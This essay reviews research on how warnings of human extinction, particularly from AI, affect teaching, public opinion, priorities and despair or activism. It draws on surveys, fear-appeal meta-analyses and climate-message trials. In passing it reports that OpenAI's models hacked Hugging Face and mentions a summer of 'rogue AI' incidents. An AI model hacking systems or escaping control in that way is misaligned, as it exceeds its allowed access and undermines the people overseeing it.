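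Cremer and Kemp raise a different worry, that students may absorb a set of values without noticing. They argue that what they call the "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. It combines longtermism with the beliefs that the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing and that people should explore becoming something more than human. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the belief about total wellbeing. In a 2007 survey of an international transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

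Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unpopular values can still be correct, but they object that these values are easy to miss. They give the example of Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's "long-term potential". This sounds neutral, but it depends on what the potential is for. Ord ranks AI as the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Someone who saw less to gain from advanced technology might want to stop it because of the same risk.

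People also easily mistake the chance of an existential catastrophe for the chance of extinction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, which includes disasters that people would survive, but Cremer and Kemp say that journalists keep reporting it as the chance of extinction. Even Torres, who has written at length about how people misuse the word "extinction", seems to make this mistake in the article for health professionals, which cites Ord's book and gives a range of "roughly 16% to 30%" for human extinction. A student who has learned to ask exactly what a probability refers to would catch the mistake.

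### Two lessons on one sentence

The difference between teaching and advocacy can't be that teachers have no opinions. It has more to do with what they allow students to do. Four tests seem reasonable, the second of them adapted from Cremer and Kemp's demand that researchers state their assumptions openly:

- Could a student reject the teacher's conclusion and still get top marks?
- Does the teacher say which claims are about facts and which are about values?
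- Do students meet the best objections in the words of people who believe them?
- Does the teacher judge the lesson by what students can now explain, or by how many of them came to agree?

Suppose two teachers each spend an hour on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. One reads it aloud, points out the Nobel laureate and the company bosses among the signatories, and shows an interview in which an expert describes how AI could kill everyone. The students discuss how they feel about it and then write to their member of parliament asking for action. Everything they hear may be true, but the lesson fails all four tests. It gives a student who thinks the statement is exaggerated nothing to do except write a letter they don't believe.

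The other teacher hands out the sentence and asks students what it claims and leaves open. They separate the factual question of whether AI could cause extinction from the question of what a government should give up to prevent it. Half the class reads Swoboda and colleagues, the other half reads Bareis and colleagues, and each half explains its paper to the other. For homework, everyone writes the best case they can for the side they find less convincing. This lesson counts as education, though the teacher has still chosen to spend an hour on extinction that could have gone to facial recognition or jobs.

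A lesson built around an editorial that mocks "doomsday cults" and ending with a letter against regulation would fail in the same way as the first one. The tests also don't require a teacher to give every view equal time. Price argues that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe carry the heavier burden of proof, because they would do more harm if they were wrong. A teacher can explain that argument, and even endorse it, as long as the class also hears about Pascal's mugging.

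Teaching methods can also blur the line. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) worried that studying catastrophe would make climate change look unsolvable, and proposed role-playing and simulations to show communities what they can do. People probably learn a lot from negotiating a pretend climate treaty. But one of the works the paper cites describes "a simulation game that motivates people to act on climate". That is a fine aim for a campaign, but by the last of the four tests, a lesson shouldn't be judged by how much it motivates people.

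### Courses on the end of the world

Universities teach this subject, and the best-known course is probably the University of Chicago's "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World". The astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans developed it before the Covid-19 pandemic. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, more than 75 undergraduates enrolled when they taught it online in spring 2021. The 2024 syllabus, Holz and Evans (2024), *Are We Doomed?*, starts with nuclear war, and students read an article on how a nuclear war "would kill you—and almost everyone else".

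Holz told Newswise that "it's not a class where we came in with an agenda", but the first session makes that a little harder to accept. Holz chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The students read the Clock's latest statement, and the guest was Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin* at the time. Teachers can reasonably use their own work, but a second guest who thinks the Clock is a publicity device would have been useful.

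Geoffrey Hinton also spoke to the class that year, by video, about AI. Galchen, who wrote about the class, describes him as cheerful and apparently certain that everything would go terribly wrong. Hinton, then 76, said that he had timed his life perfectly and was "going to die before the end", and the students, most of them born in this century, laughed. A critic might call that normalisation, but people have always joked about death, and nobody can tell from a laugh whether the students cared less about the end of the world or were just being polite to a famous visitor.

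Columbia University offers a course that treats the end of the world as history. It begins with religious movements that expected the end, and looks at people who experienced something like it in the Black Death or colonial conquest. Students learn ways to assess risk and study how people misjudge it. They also learn that efforts to prevent catastrophe have had large consequences, including "preventative" wars. This is valuable because students who learned only about the dangers might not consider whether a remedy could be worse.

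Neither university seems to have published an evaluation of its course, so the claim that such classes improve reasoning still lacks evidence. Nuclear education gives reason for caution, since university students who took an evening course in the 1980s ended up more afraid of war but no more confident that they could prevent it.

A proper test wouldn't be hard to run. If a class is oversubscribed, the university could admit students by lottery, then question both those admitted and those turned away before the term, at the end and a year later. It could ask them to explain the best argument against their own view, to spot the error in a news story that confuses catastrophe with extinction, and to say how bad the end of humanity would be. The last question would directly test the charge that the debate fosters a death culture.

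## How do different ways of presenting extinction risk change public opinion?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports surveys of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States on how bad human extinction would be. The surveys did not test whether a university course changes people's views. In the first sample, of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. When asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, they gave an average answer of 6 out of 7.

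The researchers then tried a version of Parfit's comparison on 1,251 British people. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

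Each participant saw one of five versions of the question, chosen at random. In one version zebras died instead of people, and in another people became sterile but nobody was killed. A third added a short reminder to think about the long term, pointing out that humanity could recover from losing most of its members and go on to a long future, but not from losing all of them. The last promised a future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

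| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile, nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. People seem to think first about the victims. More of them seem to notice what else extinction would end when there are fewer deaths to think about or when someone mentions the future.

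A few sentences about the future doubled the share in both countries, so most people probably don't have a settled answer to Parfit's question. Schubert and colleagues warn that the answers people gave without those sentences may not be their considered views. The answers people gave after reading them may not be either, because those participants had read the main longtermist consideration and nothing against it. A paragraph about how much suffering a long future might contain could have shifted their answers the other way.

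Specialists may not realise how unusual their views are. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 86% of those who gave the usual ranking found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version. When campaigners say "extinction", they may be thinking of the lost future, while most of their audience is thinking of the people who would die.

The experiment is some evidence against the death culture charge, because briefly thinking about the future made extinction look worse compared with other disasters. But in both countries, the share who ranked the outcomes in the usual order was about 5 percentage points lower with the reminder than without it, which is weak evidence for the charge. That difference could easily be due to chance or to people misreading a longer text. Participants answered straight away, so we don't know how they would have felt a month later.

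### Calling extinction a priority

The belief that extinction is bad looks fairly stable. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found in surveys that 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants thought it would be bad if humanity died out within a century. Another 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

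How much priority people give to reducing extinction risk depends heavily on how they are asked. Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, they placed extinction sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Ranking requires people to weigh extinction against other issues, which they don't have to do when agreeing with a statement.

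Coleman and colleagues also tried to change those priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about human extinction. The median answer was 20% in the comparison group and 9.5% among people who had considered the city first. But when participants weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare on a scale from -3 to +3, the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64, a difference that could be due to chance.

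In another experiment, half of the 568 American participants took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. They had the same priorities as the participants who took no lesson, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the other group. Teaching people to reason about catastrophe evidently doesn't necessarily make them think it more likely.

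The two comparison groups averaged +0.54 and -0.68 on the same scale, a larger difference than the effect in either experiment. One possible reason is that the first questionnaire spelled out that extinction meant "the entire human population being killed" and the second did not. The two experiments had different participants, so this is only a guess, but it fits what Schubert and colleagues found about how people react to victims.

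### Is there only so much worry to go round?

The "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can worry about only so much at once, is the usual explanation of how talk of extinction could distract people from AI's present harms. Elke Weber, who used the idea to explain reactions to climate change, argued that people can't save or borrow attention as they can money.

Agar and Vilaça add that the pool doesn't go to the threats that most deserve it. They borrow the term "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers treat them as having exceptional powers. Conservationists see something similar when the public adores the Siberian tiger and ignores the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça see a hostile superintelligence as a charismatic threat, like the tiger, and climate change as an uncharismatic one, like the mole-rat.

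Agar and Vilaça distinguish good, or *intrinsic*, reasons for worrying more about a threat from bad, or *extrinsic*, ones. New evidence about the threat is an intrinsic reason, and anything else, such as a well-made film, is extrinsic. Viewers of the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects most of humanity, might have worried more about fungi for an extrinsic reason. A scientific paper reporting such infections in mice would have been an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça think ChatGPT gave people some intrinsic reason to worry more about superintelligence, and that films such as *Terminator* account for part of the increase in worry.

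Agar and Vilaça make two claims without presenting data. The first is that people worry about superintelligence more than the evidence warrants. Showing this requires saying how dangerous superintelligence is, a question they deliberately leave open. The second, which researchers can test, is that the extra worry reduces people's worry about something else.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided one test of whether a large new worry displaces existing ones. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants rated it a bigger threat than the virus. Other studies, summarised in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, found that worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic, as did online discussion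 and attention to news about it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts the finite pool with a rival hypothesis, that worry about one danger spreads to others. Both hypotheses could be true of different people, and the two effects could roughly cancel out in an average.

### Headlines about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test on AI, three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A comparison group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in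 writing wouldn't affect the results.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third may have been chance. This suggests that worrying about existential risk doesn't make people worry less about immediate harms. Every group in the third experiment thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

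One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The third experiment, with a larger sample, found a rise of 0.11, which could also be due to chance. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, but "do not distract" is a little too strong for the paper's title. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

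The design also let participants give every harm a high score, because they rated each one separately. Weber's hypothesis, however, is about attention, which people have to divide over weeks and months. Five headlines are also far fewer than someone who follows AI news reads in a year.

### Newsrooms and legislatures

Many complaints about distraction concern institutions more than survey participants. An editorial in *Nature*, which Price discusses, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cites Domínguez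 Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are being diverted.

A front page has room for only a few stories, and a parliamentary committee that spends the morning on rogue AI can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. So the idea of a finite pool of worry may describe institutions better than people. The studies of the pandemic offer tentative support for this, since news coverage of the climate could shrink while the British panel stayed as concerned as before.

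Because space is limited, an extinction story might replace one about biased hiring software, but it might instead replace one about football. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually adds to others rather than replacing them. A politician who first became interested in AI because of extinction might well go on to ask about hiring software. Researchers could test this by counting stories about AI's present harms before and after a burst of extinction coverage, such as the one that followed Coxon's resignation, though they would have to allow for other news at the time.

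Some members of the public think extinction risk competes with other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* follows up a survey in which 59% of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change. If those proportions hold generally, about 9% of the public rejects the statement for that reason.

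### News items and a lecture

The studies that report the largest effects of media coverage mostly lack a comparison group. *Paper Summary* describes one such study, by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of these risks. Ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

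Some of that rise may have come from the method, because people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Georgiadis also reports that awareness increased in 40% of participants, meaning they listed AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or moved it up their list. But she grouped people who moved it down with those who hadn't changed. If some participants carelessly gave different lists each time, their random rises would inflate the 40%, with no offset for random falls. She didn't test how long the effect lasted. A follow-up study, *AI X-risk in the News*, found that an item from *The Economist* raised people's concern by more than 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, perhaps because readers trusted the source.

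*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a roughly hour-long talk at Harvard. Soares was not a neutral researcher, because he was also the speaker, the co-author of the book under discussion (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence. Kestin interviewed him on stage and raised objections. Of the about 180 people there, 89 answered questions before and after the event.

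The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies faced little outside interference, rose from about 51% to 57%. These people were already far more worried than most, as expected given the book's title. Those new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

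Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But people had become surer of views they had acquired within the hour, which is also a reason to doubt that confidence shows how firm an opinion is. A good speaker on the other side might have made them equally sure of the opposite.

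### Which warnings do people respond to?

Campaigners who want the public to demand regulation have also tested extinction against other subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried out messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. A ranking of messages can't show which of these explanations is right, or whether people found the warning implausible.

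Trippenbach and colleagues treat the film *The Day After* as an exception. They think it changed opinion and policy because many people in 1983 remembered bombed cities. But most studies of the film found almost no change in viewers' opinions on policy, so it may not have been an exception.

A larger British trial got a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur who wants more public pressure for regulation, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These are index scores, not percentages of readers willing to act. The organisation's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, makes its practical aim clear, which is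 a reason to look closely at the method. But the result is inconvenient for anyone who campaigns about extinction, which makes it a little more believable.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that extinction warnings could become more persuasive if they cited different evidence. The political consultancy ran focus groups in July and August. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with the story of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the hack, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

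In Agar and Vilaça's terms, the second script gave people an intrinsic reason to worry. But the consultants also made other changes, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber. They give no figures for the effect, and a few focus groups can't represent the country.

Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children before moving on to catastrophe. If campaigners follow that advice, the extinction debate will draw attention *to* present harms. Critics might still object that campaigners are using those harms to introduce the subject of extinction.

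Support for regulation seems to depend less on the framing. Participants in Engagious's first round backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that support for oversight remained when the question was asked in different ways. Most questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it. Campaigners for safety tests may therefore not need to persuade people that humanity could die out.

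### What the polls of 2026 can show

The level of public concern about extinction depends on what people are asked. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. But only 27% thought AI extinction was likely in a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* puts concern that "a technology" will end the human race at 41%. People can be concerned about a possibility without expecting it, so these results don't contradict one another.

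A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI among their two most important issues. That could be a sign of normalisation, but they may also have answered "likely" without much thought, or had two more pressing concerns, such as the cost of rent and healthcare. Coleman and colleagues' participants had already ranked extinction low in March 2024, so this year's warnings didn't cause the low priority.

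Opinion about AI in general is getting worse. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported on a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In the same poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

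The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* shows the clearest trend on extinction. Since December 2022 the group has asked Americans to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. The share who mention AI without prompting rose from 7% to 12%, 15%, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. With 300 respondents, sampling error alone could put each figure off by about 5 points, but the latest rise is probably too large to be chance. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) used a similar question and found that 9% of British adults mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

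People can list only three causes in response to this question, so anyone who adds AI to a full list has to drop another cause, even if they worry about that cause as much as before.

The Observatory guesses that the rise was caused by AI's faster progress and a summer of incidents with rogue AI that the media covered heavily. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that groups worried about AI escaping human control were also recruiting people who make online videos, including some who usually covered romance novels, to spread the warning. Over the same months people were reading about job losses and the electricity bills of data centres. Public concern can also increase coverage, because editors publish more about extinction when readers are already anxious about it.

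We can't separate these causes by looking at a trend, because nearly everyone was exposed to all of them at once. Campaigners could better measure the effect of their videos by advertising them in some randomly chosen cities but not in others, then polling both groups a few months later. Until somebody does that, a rise from 24% to 34% is consistent with the videos having worked, but also with the hacking of Hugging Face having caused the whole rise.

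## Do warnings of catastrophe lead to despair or to action?

People who come to see AI as a likely cause of extinction may join a campaign, or they may decide that nothing they do will matter. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people react to frightening messages, mostly about health. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. A typical one explains what tetanus does to the body and urges the reader to get vaccinated.

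*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about alcohol, summarises one of the most widely used theories of how people respond to warnings, the extended parallel process model. On this theory, people who think they can do something effective try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who don't think so try to control their fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or getting annoyed with whoever raised it. To think they can do something effective, people need two beliefs. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action works, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that they can carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that they could quit.

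If the theory is right, warnings of extinction should cause despair mainly when they frighten people without offering a remedy they believe in.

On average, fear appeals work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Those who received the more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended. This means a random person who got that message would be more persuaded than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended or that doing so would work, and 0.21 when it did not.

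Leaving out the remedy roughly halved the effect of a fear appeal but did not reverse it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, so the additional fear seems to have neither helped nor harmed.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) drew on 158 comparisons and found that fear appeals worked better when they told people that the recommended action was effective. Telling people that they were capable of taking the action made no clear difference. This is a problem for anyone who warns about extinction, because most people know how to write to a politician but doubt that the letter will help.

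There is the least evidence on hopeless messages, the kind critics worry about most. In 17 of the comparisons, the message cast doubt on its own remedy, with no clear effect on what people did or intended to do. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that few researchers run such studies because they consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence.

### Why extinction is not like tetanus

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health. Fear appeals about cancer had some of the largest effects, while those about environmental topics had an average effect close to zero across 11 comparisons. Extinction is more like an environmental problem than like cancer, since one person's actions hardly change the outcome.

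A tetanus vaccine almost completely protects the person who gets it, but campaigning against extinction barely changes the campaigner's own risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people campaign for AI regulation and cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each has reduced their own risk of dying by one in 100 million, which is too little to justify giving up an evening. But the same reduction applies to all 8.2 billion people alive, so each campaigner has saved 82 lives in expectation. Someone who thinks "nothing I do will make a difference" is nearly right about their own survival but badly wrong about everyone's. Frightening people about their own deaths may therefore be a poor way to recruit them.

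The health studies also recorded whether people agreed with the message, intended to follow it or did follow it, not whether they despaired. Someone can book a cancer screening and still feel despair. In about four-fifths of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, participants answered on the day they saw the message, whereas people live with warnings of extinction for years.

Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a flipchart without one.

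### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people cope with the knowledge that they will die by clinging to whatever makes them feel valuable, such as their self-esteem or their culture. In the best-known experiments, some participants write about their own death and others write about a mundane topic, such as watching television. Everyone then judges essays that praise or criticise their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the critic more harshly. If it is right, talk of extinction could make people more nationalistic without their knowing why.

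The Many Labs 4 project, which reported its results in 2022, repeated a 1994 version of the experiment in more than a dozen laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, whether or not the theory's founders had advised the laboratory. Supporters of the theory dispute how the project analysed its data.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals, 89 of which explicitly mentioned death. One prediction was that mentioning death would make a message less effective when it asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as a suntan. The average effect was lower for messages that mentioned death (-0.11) than for those that didn't (0.48), but the second figure came from only six samples and the difference could easily be due to chance. The other two predictions also failed.

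The theory would be hard to apply here even if it were well confirmed. People can take comfort from a culture that will outlive them, but extinction would end that culture too. So we can't assume that people who read about human extinction react like people who have just written about their own funeral.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Of the subjects that have been studied in many experiments, climate change is the closest to human extinction, because it is also a global danger that individuals can do little about. The most famous result on gloomy messages comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They suspected that dire predictions threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by deciding that global warming isn't real.

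Their first experiment involved 97 Berkeley students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Some read an article that ended with the terrible things to come, and others read a version that ended with possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the first version and less so after the second. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the other experiment, in which 45 online participants unscrambled sentences meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before they saw a dire message.

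These samples are small. Splitting 97 students by article and by strength of belief leaves about 24 in each group, so a few unusual people in one group could produce the whole result. A decade later, psychologists still disagreed about how dire messages and solutions work together, as Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*.

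A far larger trial has since tested a gloomy message. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a passage from a literary text. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a deliberately boring task, picking out certain numbers from a screen, and each completed page paid for one tree through a donation to a tree-planting charity.

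The gloomy message affected these outcomes very differently:

- Willingness to share the fact rose by 12.1 percentage points, the largest increase from any of the exercises.
- Belief in climate change and support for climate policies did not change on average, according to a member of the team writing on the website Resilience.
- Support for climate policies seemed to fall among people who had started with low or moderate belief in climate change.
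- People completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task.

The average result for belief goes against the simplest reading of Feinberg and Willer's work, that gloomy messages make people deny the problem. Policy support fell among doubters, which is closer to what Feinberg and Willer predicted, but the trial sorted people by their belief in climate change rather than in a just world.

Despair may not explain the fall in tree planting, although the fall looks like the best evidence for it. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention helplessness as one possible explanation, since planting a few trees may seem futile to someone who has just read about a planetary disaster. But three other exercises also reduced tree planting. One was an appeal to work together. Another was writing a letter to a child in the future about what one is doing for the climate, which raised support for climate policies more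 than any other exercise.

The four exercises also took the most time. People who have spent longer on a survey may have less patience for a tedious task at the end. Some exercises still reduced tree planting after the researchers adjusted for time, so boredom probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

A later experiment supports the more mundane explanation for at least one of them. Presenting climate change as an immediate, local threat reduced tree planting in the large trial, but *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that the same approach made people more willing to exert effort.

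It is hard to get people to make sacrifices with any kind of message. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. People who don't donate after a warning may therefore not be in despair, since they probably wouldn't have donated after a cheerful message either.

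### People who expect the end

Short experiments can't show what it is like to believe for years that humanity is finished, but surveys can at least find people who believe it. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports the survey that Pinker used as evidence of fatalism. Of the 2,073 adults surveyed, 24% thought there was at least an even chance that humans would be wiped out within a century.

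Participants also said whether they agreed with six statements, two for each of three responses to the future, which Randle and Eckersley call nihilism, fundamentalism and activism. These are the shares who agreed:

| Statement (shortened) | Extinction less than 50% likely | Extinction at least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 44% | 60% |
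| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 32% | 38% |
| We are facing a final conflict between good and evil | 29% | 58% |
| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31% | 47% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a global movement for a better world | 69% | 65% |

People who expected extinction were more likely to agree with the first four statements, and the small differences on the last two could be due to chance. Critics can fairly say that expecting extinction went along with more withdrawal but not with more activism.

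But it wasn't associated with less activism either. Since 60% of the people who expected extinction agreed with the first statement and 77% agreed that we must transform our way of life, at least 37% must have agreed with both. Many of the people Randle and Eckersley would classify as nihilists on one question were activists on another. Agreeing that the world needs to change is also much easier than working to change it, so we can learn little from the survey about what either group did.

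The largest difference was in belief in a final conflict between good and evil, but this belief may well be a cause of expecting extinction rather than a result of it. Someone who learned as a child that the world will end in such a battle has a reason to expect extinction that is unrelated to scientists' warnings.

People who thought extinction likely also reported more stress. The correlation was 0.15, so differences in one explain only about 2% of the differences in the other. Randle and Eckersley think bleak expectations may damage people's health, but they describe the evidence as "largely correlational and conjectural". Stress may equally make people pessimistic.

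### Distress, protest and violence over AI

In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share that called extinction likely in the voter poll of mid-2026. In the same YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares the two figures and raises the question of how the belief affects people who read that AI may kill everyone and then ask a chatbot to draft an email.

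Continuing to use chatbots isn't good evidence of fatalism. Giving them up would barely affect the companies that make them, let alone the risk. Someone can also use one every day and still vote for a pause in AI development.

Following people over time would give better evidence. Researchers don't seem to have tracked whether people who become convinced that AI will end humanity get depressed, put off having children or stop saving for a pension. To avoid frightening anyone for the sake of the study, they could recruit people who had already bought tickets to a talk on the subject, measure their mood and plans beforehand and a year later, and compare them with people who went to a talk on something else. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the two audiences would differ in other ways, but it would still be useful.

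So far the evidence is mostly stories about individuals. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, was far from fatalistic. But journalists report on people who resign publicly, and are unlikely to hear about a student who read Coxon's post and quietly stopped going to lectures. News stories will therefore make warnings seem more likely to prompt action than they are.

The low score for extinction in Social Change Lab's British trial suggests that the prospect energises few people, either because people despair or because they find the danger too far-fetched to act on.

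The evidence on violence is mainly expert opinion. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a concern that people may become desperate when they hear that AI's spread is inevitable and disruptive. As the headline shows, the experts are criticizing people who promote AI, so this isn't evidence that warnings of extinction cause violence. It is consistent with the idea that people do worse when they hear that nothing can stop what is coming, whether they hear it from people who promote AI or from people who warn about it.

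Surveys couldn't settle whether warnings lead to violence, because such violence is so rare. If 53% of American adults expect AI to destroy humanity, that is roughly 140 million people. If one in ten million of them attacked somebody because of that belief, there would be 14 attackers, enough to frighten people who work at AI companies but far too few for a poll to detect. Both sides could then be right, since a warning might leave almost everyone peaceful and still push a few people to violence. Investigators would have to study the attackers one by one and ask whether they had been violent before, and whether they would have found another cause without this one.

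### Fear, hope or both

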